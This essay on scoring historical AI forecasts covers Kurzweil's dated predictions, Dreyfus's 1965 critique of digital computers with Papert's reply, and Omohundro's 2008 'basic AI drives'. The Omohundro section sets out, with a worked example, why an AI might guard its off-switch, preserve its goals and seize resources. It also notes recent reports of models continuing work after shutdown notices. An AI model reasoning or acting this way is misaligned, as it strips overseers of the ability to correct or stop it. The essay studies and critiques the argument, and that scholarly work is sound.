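Suppose that an essay has two plausible readings. On reading A, its argument gives some outcome a probability of 0.9. On reading B it is silent, so someone who accepts the essay has no more reason to expect the outcome than anyone else. The baseline is 0.3. The scorer studies the contemporaneous record, decides that B is the more natural reading, and gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75. The probability of the outcome according to the text is then a weighted average:

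0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45

The likelihood ratio is the probability the essay gave to what happened, divided by the baseline probability. If the essay gives an outcome a probability of 0.45 and the baseline is 0.3, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.5 if the outcome occurs and 0.55 / 0.7 = 0.79 if it does not. A ratio above 1 counts in the essay's favour, and one below 1 counts against it. Someone who had given the essay's argument a 50 per cent chance of being right should now put it at 60 per cent if the outcome occurred, or 44 per cent if it did not.

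Now suppose that the essay is worthless as a guide, and the outcome simply happens with its baseline probability of 0.3. The ratio then averages 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.79 = 1.0. This holds for any weights, provided that the scorer fixes them in advance. If the text gives the outcome a probability p and the baseline is b, the average is

b × (p / b) + (1 − b) × ((1 − p) / (1 − b)) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An essay that contains no information about the outcome therefore gains nothing on average.

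A reader who picks the weights after seeing the outcome can give the essay a much higher score. If the outcome occurs, this reader decides that the author meant A all along and sets the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The essay's probability becomes 0.84 and the ratio 2.8. If the outcome doesn't occur, the reader decides that the author never meant A and uses B alone, which gives a ratio of 1.0. The average is now 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.54, which gives the essay credit it hasn't earned.

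| How the reader chose the weights | Ratio if the outcome occurs | Ratio if it does not | Average if the baseline is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75, fixed in advance | 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, fixed in advance | 2.8 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 after success, B alone after failure | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.54 |

As the middle row shows, a reader who was sure of A beforehand can justifiably use the 2.8, but must then accept a ratio of 0.23 if the outcome does not occur.

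The unearned credit is the probability that the reader attributes to the text after a success minus the probability they attribute to it after a failure, here 0.84 − 0.30 = 0.54. If the reader does this with ten unrelated commitments and multiplies the ratios, the credit compounds and the product averages about 75. A hostile critic can do the reverse by choosing B after a success and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after a failure, which gives an average ratio of 0.46.

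No formula produces the right weights. They depend on how contemporaries read the passage, how the author replied, and what the rest of the essay is about, and two careful people may disagree. It helps to show how much their disagreement changes the result. In this example, raising the weight on A from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the ratio after a success from 1.2 to 2.0. A range from Kent's chart can be handled the same way. If the essay had only one reading and called the outcome "likely", the text's probability would run from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio after a success from 2.1 to 2.9.

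### Baseline, scoring date and verdict

The baseline should come from surveys, critical reviews and rival forecasts by people who wrote before the outcome and were not persuaded by the essay. For AI arrival dates, Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave timelines. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The dates before 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years, and a baseline drawn from dates this scattered has to be a range.

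It is also not obvious who counts as informed. The same paper reports that experts' dates were about as scattered as non-experts' dates, but AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* explains a flaw in the comparison. The researchers had in effect sorted predictions by whether they relied on expert authority, rather than by whether an expert made them. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, were in both groups.

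A baseline set after the event tends to be too high. In the worked example, an error of 8.7 percentage points, the average among Fischhoff's students, would raise the baseline from 0.3 to about 0.39 and cut the credit for a success from 1.5 to 1.33.

The scoring date is the date at which the scorer compares the commitment with what has happened. If the author gave a deadline, the scorer uses it. The Dartmouth organisers gave themselves one summer, so later progress on language doesn't count towards their claim. If the author gave no deadline, the scorer has to pick a date and say so. The choice must not depend on the news, because someone who waits for a striking event before scoring an essay is choosing the moment when it looks best.

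For an undated claim, the scorer should estimate the probability the essay implies for the outcome *by the scoring date*. An author who was nearly sure that machines would eventually deceive people may have thought it unlikely within twenty years, in which case 0.9 would be the wrong probability to score.

Finally, the scorer gives a separate verdict for each reading. In the worked example, after a success the scorer would report that the essay is confirmed under reading A and makes no prediction under reading B, along with the weights and a combined ratio of 1.5. A commitment that cannot yet be tested has no ratio.

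### How Kurzweil's predictions fared

The largest test in the 2014 paper uses a book that did give dates, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Nine people made 531 assessments in total, and one of them rated all 172 statements. Each person received the list in a different random order, so nobody could start with favourites.

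*Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* reproduces the instructions to assessors, which help them avoid hindsight. A statement counts as a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Assessors should interpret vague words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have. They should not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, because hindsight can make them seem more specific than they were. For example, "two mighty towers will fall" now seems to refer to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it could also have meant the collapse of two institutions or the film of a Tolkien novel. Assessors could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, which favoured Kurzweil.

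| Who scored | Number of statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers, in random order | 172 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia, choosing their own statements | 171 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Kurzweil | 147 | 127 correct or "essentially correct" (86%) |
| Kurzweil, in another count | 108 | 102 correct (94%) |

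Armstrong and colleagues say that Kurzweil commissioned the investigations behind the last two scores, and they treat both as self-assessments. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, presents the count of 127 as his own review, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the score out of 108 as his self-assessment. Others have repeated the higher scores. Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis praising a "stunning 86% accuracy rate".

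Much of the gap comes from choosing how to read a prediction after the outcome is known. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marks this as true because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and wear iPods as pins. He argues that nobody should judge a prediction from the 1990s by today's idea of a "personal computer", which is the right principle. But applying it requires evidence about what readers in 1999 would have pictured, and few of them would have called a phone in a pocket a computer embedded in clothing. He also counts twelve predictions that were a few years from coming true as "essentially correct", arguing that he had made his predictions by the decade.

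The two sides also counted differently. In a discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer recalled rating two consecutive statements. The first, that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, was rated false, and the second, that local roads were still mostly conventional, was rated true. Together they look like one ambitious prediction that failed, but counted separately they give a score of 50 per cent. Because the three lists divide the same book into 172, 147 and 108 statements, their percentages would not be comparable even if everyone had agreed about the facts.

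There is also no baseline, so the 42 per cent is hard to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, though they concede that this is very difficult to judge in hindsight. Commenters on the results asked how often chance, or another forecaster, would have been right. One of them remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins whether they agreed with each prediction. If that copy survives, it would be a better baseline than anything a scorer could reconstruct now.

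*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* repeated the exercise with new volunteers, who rated 105 statements on the same scale, again in random order. According to a reader's comment on a reposted copy of *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), they rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true and 50 per cent false. That is a weak source, but a fall from 42 to 24 per cent in statements rated true or weakly true would fit the usual pattern of longer-range forecasts being less accurate.

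### Readers who don't know the answer

Kurzweil's assessors knew who had written the predictions and had to know the outcomes to rate them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend assessing non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them, because people who admire someone in one field tend to trust that person in other fields. If this is impossible, they suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber wrote the text and checking that the judgement stays the same.

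Hiding the outcome is harder, since nearly everyone who can follow an essay about AI in 2026 knows what AI systems now do. One remedy is to divide the work between two people. The first lists the claims and weights the readings, using a copy without the author's name. The second, who has not seen the essay, answers factual questions about what has happened. The first person still knows a good deal about the world, but has not been told which outcome is in dispute. The experiment by Salmen and colleagues in the previous section suggests that this helps, because bias largely disappeared once the outcome was no longer on the page.

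A language model trained only on text written before the outcome might be a better solution, because it could read an essay from 2008 without information about what happened afterwards. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily later information gets in when researchers test models on past events.

A question's wording can reveal its answer. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveller couldn't yet know that it was no. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set and at least 10 per cent in another. Similarly, asking a model what an old essay implied about deceptive machines suggests that deceptive machines have since become important. The scorer can reduce this hint by asking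 about every claim on the list, including forgotten ones.

Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about the American Electoral College, although the date had little connection with it until the riot of 6 January 2021. Human scorers are affected too, because a modern search engine will tend to lead them to the old passages that later events made famous when they assemble the contemporaneous record.

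A model's official training cutoff doesn't guarantee that its answers are free of later information either. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit.

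The easiest approach is to tell a current model to forget later events. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past* (2026) studies such prompts. Its basic prompt tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. Fischhoff gave students nearly the same instruction, and they mostly could not follow it. A model's training differs from a student's memory, but a scorer should still have evidence that the prompt works before relying on it.

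Other researchers keep later text out of the training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes filtering by date both the text a model first learns language from and the examples that teach it to follow instructions. One check is to look for subjects that became important only after 1999. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions families of models with a cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024, so one of them could roughly stand in for a reader from 2008. But the largest has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards.

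Two studies tested models with much earlier cutoffs. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913, then measured its surprisal (how improbable a text is under the model) on short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose around the cutoff, while that of an ordinary modern model stayed roughly flat. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a similar test on a larger model trained on text from before 1931. Its surprisal rose most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

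The cutoffs have a real effect, but the models answer few questions about their own times correctly and still pick up a few later facts. Luo and colleagues asked several such models about events from before their cutoffs, counting an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some real information. Their own best model got 6.2 per cent right, and Talkie got 34.5 per cent. On a looser standard that ignores the year, the two models also answered correctly about 0.6 and 0.9 per cent of events after their cutoffs, respectively. Talkie could name the American president in 1936. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own model's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first volume.

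A model can also have a low leakage figure simply because it has learned very little. One smaller model leaked nothing, but it also failed every question about its own period. The baseline should represent an informed person of the time, and a model that recalls only a third of the major events before its cutoff does not. Current models trained only on older text are therefore a poor guide to what people expected in 2008.

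Current models can still help with earlier steps, such as listing an essay's claims or suggesting rival readings the scorer has missed. A suggested reading can be useful even if the model's training data includes the outcome, because the scorer has to find support for it in the essay or in records from the time before giving it any weight.

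## Dreyfus on the limits of digital computers, 1965

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a prominent early critic of AI. For almost sixty years, people have cited one of his papers both as proof that he was right and as proof that he was wrong. The paper is dated December 1965 and grew out of a talk he gave in August 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND thought he was hiring an impartial critic. Armer held the paper back for a time, then released it, and it became a best seller.

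Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* with predictions from within the field, including one made in 1957 by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Dreyfus found that most branches of AI had started with quick successes on easy tasks and then stalled. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold.

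### Reports and forecasts in the 1965 paper

Dreyfus thought progress had stalled because digital computers work with separate, exactly defined items. He thought people can also do three things that such machines cannot: respond to cues they are not attending to, see what is essential in a problem, and leave a meaning vague until the task requires more precision.

In chess, the number of possible lines of play multiplies with every move, so a program needs rules of thumb for discarding most of them and will sometimes discard the winning line. Dreyfus argued that a human player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts to calculate. He concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page he conceded that this was only a practical objection in a finite game like chess, since a machine could in principle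 calculate everything.

On language, Dreyfus followed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher. In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would allow a computer to work this out, since it would need an endless supply of facts about the world. Dreyfus added that the problem is circular, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also need settling.

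Recognizing patterns seemed to Dreyfus to require all three human abilities. People can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by comparing it with a typical one, even if no single feature is common to all Cézannes. The programs he knew of instead worked through lists of features.

| Subject | What Dreyfus reported about programs in 1965 | What he claimed about digital computers in general |
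|---|---|---|
| Chess | "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" | Chess is open to them "to only a small extent" |
| Ambiguity in language | Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation, and the main problems remained | "The digital computer by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance" |
| Pattern recognition | Programs recognized a few simple patterns under narrow conditions | Recognizing varied and distorted patterns is "totally intractable" |
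| The future | Progress had slowed dramatically | "Significant developments" in the harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort" |

The claims in the last column vary in firmness, and Dreyfus was more confident that progress had a boundary than about where it lay. In his chart of intelligent activities, he wrote "None" for the kinds of program suited to the area containing everyday language and distorted patterns. But he also wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer rules of thumb would go. He said in one place that the boundary "may be near" and in another that current difficulties "suggest" it is.

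### Papert's reply and the MacHack game

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He divided Dreyfus's argument into the claims that digital computers are limited in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. He thought the claim about a limit in principle was either too vague to assess or equally true of human beings. On stagnation, he pointed out that Dreyfus had taken most of his evidence from an anthology of very early work.

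Papert also answered the circularity problem. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, neither unknown can be found without the other, yet x = 100 and y = 1 solves both. He accused Dreyfus of repeatedly mistaking his own inability to imagine a method for proof that there was none. He also objected that Dreyfus had ignored the size of computers. In what looks like the best forecast in the exchange, Papert wrote that even if the early programs had failed because their tasks were too much for the machines, a computer with "a thousand or a million times as much capacity" might succeed.

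In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game database entry *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Papert wrote that the program "very roundly trounced" him. The chess.com article *MacHack Attack* describes a closer game, in which Dreyfus threatened the program's queen and the program had to keep checking his king until it could force an exchange.

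Mac Hack Ⅵ's one game against Dreyfus, who later called himself a "rank amateur" (*The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, 2017), proves little about its strength, and its tournament results are better evidence. In January 1967 it scored half a point in five games, earned a provisional rating of 1239 and struck a reporter as "a beginner", according to a report reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017). By spring it had beaten a player rated 1510. The summary of the Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) gives it a rating of 1400 for 1967, the level of a good high-school player.

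SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game beside Dreyfus's words "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have made the statement if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

Dreyfus was right that the sentence is a progress report, since it begins with "Still" and goes on to say that the championship Simon had promised was only two years away. It was also accurate. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, a review in an engineering journal, called MacHack the first program to play "a creditable amateur tournament game" and described earlier programs as weak or limited to a reduced version of chess.

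But Papert was right that the paper made a forecast, because Dreyfus had put chess in an area where significant developments had to wait for another kind of computer. Papert argued that either MacHack was not a significant development, in which case the nearby "boundary" lay above the level of most human players, or it was one, and Dreyfus's way of finding the boundary had failed its first test. Readers had taken the paper as a forecast even before the game. A 1966 magazine item, reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, summed up the paper's answer to Simon as "computers can't, and won't".

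Later accounts made Dreyfus's claim even stronger. In an interview quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt recalled Dreyfus saying, in effect, that computers would "never be any good for chess". According to a post on the academic blog CASTAC, Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child. In 1965 he wrote only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

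### What Dreyfus later said he had meant

Armstrong and colleagues disregard Dreyfus's later denial that he had called AI's achievements impossible, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

However, the denial can be compared with an earlier article, which Dreyfus published in 1967 and Papert quotes. In it, Dreyfus wrote that he was not arguing "that no computer could produce intelligent behavior", since the brain is an information-processing device and produces it, but that "a certain kind of computer", the digital kind, could not. He wrote this within about two years of the RAND paper, when the outcome was still unknown, so it belongs to the contemporaneous record.

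This supports half of the later defence, since Dreyfus did not think that intelligent machines were impossible, and the 1965 paper ends by recommending research on machines that could process information the way people do. It also refutes the other half, because the achievements in question were all made on digital computers.

Dreyfus has one more possible defence. In 1965 he accepted that the brain obeys physics, so a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe it and produce the same results. He thought this was no help in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. A digital computer that behaved intelligently by fully simulating a brain would therefore not have contradicted him in principle, but present systems do not work that way.

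### Ambiguity after sixty years

The 2014 assessment is mostly admiring. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work "very prescient" and believe it could have improved AI research if it had been less antagonistic. They credit him with noticing the cycle of early success and disappointment, and with understanding why ambiguity would be hard for computers. In their view his mistake was to push his predictions to extremes. They point out that digital machines had by then beaten everyone at chess, produced understandable translations and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

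How much credit Dreyfus deserves for a forecast depends on what informed people already expected. He predicted a general slowdown against the views of Simon and other leaders of the field, who knew far more about it than he did, so being right was impressive. His forecast that translation would be difficult was less impressive, because he took it from Bar-Hillel and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, whom he described as two of the most respected and best informed people working on it. Someone who had read them and never heard of Dreyfus would also have expected translation to go slowly.

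His stronger claim, that no digital computer would ever cope with ambiguity, has proved false. When asked to translate Bar-Hillel's story into French, current chatbots correctly render "pen" as *parc* (a playpen) rather than *stylo* (a writing pen). This is a weak test, since linguists have discussed the example since 1960 and the chatbots were probably trained on those discussions. But the chatbots also handle newly invented sentences of the same kind, with occasional mistakes.

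Arguing that the systems don't really understand the story doesn't help Dreyfus, because he put such questions aside at the start of his paper. He asked how far a digital computer could show "simple intelligent behavior" of the kind seen in children, and one of his examples was reading sentences. The systems' occasional mistakes don't help him either. Papert had already complained in 1968 that Dreyfus was comparing machines with human beings who never make mistakes.

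The paper contains a better forecast about language, which its admirers could emphasize more. Dreyfus wrote that the only way to get a computer to understand and translate a natural language was "to program it to learn about the world". This is a conditional claim that if a digital computer ever translates well, it will have learned about the world. It has held up well, since today's systems acquired their knowledge from enormous amounts of text, though Bar-Hillel had already made much the same point. Two pages later, Dreyfus weakened this forecast by arguing that learning a language itself depends on the special human abilities, so an appeal to learning could not solve the problem.

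### Neural networks and the word "digital"

Today's language systems are neural networks. Nobody writes the rules of grammar into them. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between many simple units until the output improves. Dreyfus's admirers can now argue that the programs he attacked followed explicit rules, and that this approach lost out to a looser one inspired by the brain. His critics can answer that neural networks run on digital computers.

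A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* invites readers to conclude, as his admirers do, that the success of neural networks vindicates him. It sets that success beside two remarks. In 1993, the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that time had shown some of Dreyfus's comments to be accurate and perceptive, and in 2007 Dreyfus said, "I figure I won and it's over". Both remarks predate any network that could translate a page or hold a conversation, so they can't be evidence about what those networks show.

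The dispute depends on whether "digital computer" in the paper meant the hardware or a way of programming it with explicit rules and lists. Dreyfus gave the second reading some support by quoting the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had imagined a computer whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That describes a trained neural network quite well. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted a school of AI based on logic and symbols with one based on simulated neurons, learning and statistics, so by then, at least, Hubert distinguished between the two.

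The evidence from the 1960s mostly favours the hardware reading. Dreyfus wrote that the machines needed for everyday intelligence "could not be digital computers", and he recommended "non-digital automata" for the long run. He also knew of a pattern-recognition program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and evaluated its own features, but he classed it with the other programs as brute-force enumeration.

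Papert's memo is also useful because it describes two kinds of extremist. The "Dreyfusians" thought intelligent robots were impossible, while the romantics expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were "randomly connected" or "self-organizing". The romantics were the closest thing in 1968 to today's neural-network researchers, and Papert put Dreyfus at the opposite end from them. Papert dismissed both groups, which was not a good forecast. A weight of 0.8 on the hardware reading and 0.2 on the other seems fair, though someone writing in 2026 can't set these weights without knowing something about the outcome.

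### How the scoring date changes the result

A prediction that something will never happen can always be proven wrong later, so a sceptic's record tends to look best early on, when nothing has happened yet.

Dreyfus's view of computer chess looked right in November 1967, when Simon's ten-year forecast expired and the best program played at high-school level. Hoekenga, in *Mind over Machine*, describes how this had changed by 11 May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's forecast was off by almost thirty years, a bad miss for a ten-year forecast. But Dreyfus had expected digital computers to make only a little progress at chess, and that was now plainly wrong.

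Rough arithmetic shows the effect for language, where the outcome is that a digital computer handles everyday ambiguity about as well as people do. On the hardware reading, Dreyfus thought this would almost certainly not happen, which is 7 per cent on Kent's chart. On the other reading, he made no forecast about it, so the baseline applies. Suppose an informed opponent in 1965 would have given the outcome a 50 per cent chance by 1997 and 75 per cent by 2026.

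- In 1997 it had not happened. The paper gave that a probability of 0.84 and the opponent gave it 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1.7 in Dreyfus's favour.
- By 2026 it had happened. The paper gave that a probability of 0.21 and the opponent gave it 0.75, so the ratio is 0.27, which counts against him.

The baselines are guesses, since nobody surveyed opinion in 1965. If a more cautious opponent had given 30 and 50 per cent, the ratios would be about 1.3 and 0.3. So the scoring date matters much more than the choice of baseline, and someone who scored Dreyfus in the 1990s could reasonably have praised him for a claim that now counts heavily against him.

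Dreyfus also expected further progress in games, problem solving and translation to come only after a breakthrough in pattern recognition. He was wrong about chess, because Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. He was closer to right about translation, which neural networks transformed shortly after their breakthroughs in image and speech recognition. Pattern recognition was still unreliable outside controlled conditions in 1997, but phones now routinely unlock by recognizing their owner's face.

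The table below gives the verdicts on the hardware reading. On the other reading, the verdicts on ambiguity and patterns would be "silent" throughout.

| Commitment | January 1968 | May 1997 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program in 1965 could play amateur chess (an accurate report, not a forecast) | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Simon's ten-year prediction about chess would fail | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out |
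| Digital computers would make only a little progress at chess | Borne out so far, though Papert disagreed | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| No digital computer would cope with ambiguity in everyday language | Borne out so far | Borne out so far | Contradicted |
| No digital computer would recognize varied and distorted patterns | Borne out so far | Borne out so far | Contradicted |
| A computer that translates well will have learned about the world | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Borne out |
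| Games and translation would have to wait for a breakthrough in pattern recognition | Not yet testable | Contradicted for chess | Contradicted for chess, borne out for translation |
| Digital computers have some limit that people do not, "near or far off" | Not yet testable | Not yet testable | Not yet testable |

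## Omohundro on the drives of advanced AI, 2008

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave dangerously, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, improve itself and gather resources. Since 2025, experimenters have found that some language models keep working after being told that they are about to be shut down, and some writers treat this as confirmation of his argument.

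The text is short and easy to date. Omohundro's page for the paper (2007) offers a version revised on 25 January 2008, and the paper appeared that February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He also summarised it in a ten-minute talk in March and approved a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). This was all many years before anyone could test the argument on a real system.

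### Why a chess robot would guard its own switch

In the talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The definition covered any goal and any design, including neural networks and theorem provers. His example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

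He began with self-improvement. If the robot finds a faster way to search for moves, it plays better in every later game. A bad change would also last, and one that accidentally altered the robot's goal would misdirect everything it did afterwards. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings and make its goal explicit before changing anything.

Omohundro then argued that such a system would come to express its goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A robot that plays both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, an agent that doesn't behave as if it were doing this can lose resources and get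 nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles. Competition and natural selection correct only weaknesses that have already been exploited, but a self-improving machine could look for all its weaknesses in advance. Omohundro expected such machines to end up close to the rational agents of economics textbooks.

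A system with a utility function has a reason to protect it from change. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, a change that would be a disaster by the agent's original goal. He allowed for a few odd exceptions. A system might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. In an example he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, a system might adopt a desire for revenge to deter attacks, even though acting on that desire would harm the system itself.

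Self-protection follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off, and it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of being switched off. By giving up ten games to guard its switch, it could cut that chance to 10 per cent. Doing nothing gives 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 expected wins, and guarding the switch gives 0.9 × 990 = 891. The numbers are invented, but the argument holds whenever guarding the switch raises expected wins. The robot would also seek resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts to get them.

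Staying switched on matters to the robot only because it leads to more chess. A "drive" in this sense is not an urge like hunger, and the robot doesn't have to fear death. If a better robot with the same goal were about to take over, the old one might have no reason to resist. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a similar exception, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control. This exception matters for several experiments discussed below, in which a model is told that a successor will replace it.

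### How far the claim reaches

Omohundro claimed in the abstract that the drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He called them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He limited his claim that systems protect their utility functions to "almost all systems" and discussed the exceptions. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a restatement on his website, he similarly wrote that systems will act on these tendencies unless something explicitly contradicts them.

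So the paper's claim is conditional on someone building a sufficiently advanced AI system, with an exception for systems whose designers counteract the drives. Omohundro's unhedged "will" counts by default as "almost certain". Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, had already listed self-protection as one of four natural drives, with efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity, so it was not a passing remark that later events made prominent.

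The exception makes the claim hard to score. If an advanced machine lets people switch it off, a critic can call it a counterexample, and a defender can answer that its makers must have counteracted the drive. Omohundro didn't specify how much effort that would take. His talk suggests it would take a lot, because he expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve, and he considered it hopeless to block such efforts one by one.

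Armstrong and colleagues divided the thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design *could* end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely *would*. They thought the weak claim was nearly certain and the strong claim depended on further assumptions. They too wrote well before the experiments, since the forum version of their case study, *AI prediction case study 5*, explains that they had prepared it for the proceedings of a 2012 conference. Omohundro was making the strong claim, as his words "will" and "of any design" show, so defending only the weak claim doesn't defend everything he wrote.

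The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in 2012. He held that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". In the paper's abstract he made the stronger claim that sufficiently intelligent agents *will* pursue such goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, shows that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so the agent may not pursue it on balance. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which refers to Omohundro's paper, brought the idea to many more readers.

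Both of Bostrom's texts are part of the contemporaneous record and support reading self-preservation as a means to other ends. Other early readers disagreed about what followed from the drives. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI attacks people depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating compared with a fight it might lose. An AI that wants few resources and can get them easily may have no reason to fight. A system could therefore have every drive on Omohundro's list and still be peaceful.

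### The hidden assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues tested the strong claim against human behaviour. If an AI can have any motivation a human can have, people are possible counterexamples. Few people behave like expected-utility maximisers, some avoid improving themselves, and many reject powerful careers. The strong claim therefore holds only if advanced AIs would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or if ordinary humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues considered both ideas plausible but found no real evidence for them in Omohundro's paper.

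Their longest objection was to the step where an AI turns itself into an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem shows that other agents can exploit one that isn't a maximiser. It doesn't show that the agent will do anything about it, and there are several reasons why it might not:

- No real machine can calculate the expected utility of every action, so it would get only part of the benefit.
- A maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. A system that understands itself poorly could lose something it values and never get it back.
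- Agents can be exploitable in theory and still do well in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they don't usually lose money to the same trick again and again.
- A group of agents may all agree to stay a little irrational for the sake of getting along.

Omohundro had to assume that the benefit of becoming harder to exploit outweighs these drawbacks. This assumption is most plausible where competition is strong.

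Even if an AI were proven to maximise a utility function, its behaviour would be hard to forecast, because any sequence of decisions fits some utility function. Armstrong and colleagues therefore identified two more assumptions. One is that realistic AIs are similar enough for general statements to be true of almost all of them, perhaps because their goals are simpler than human morality. The other is that the drives would be so strong that an AI would sacrifice everything else to its goals.

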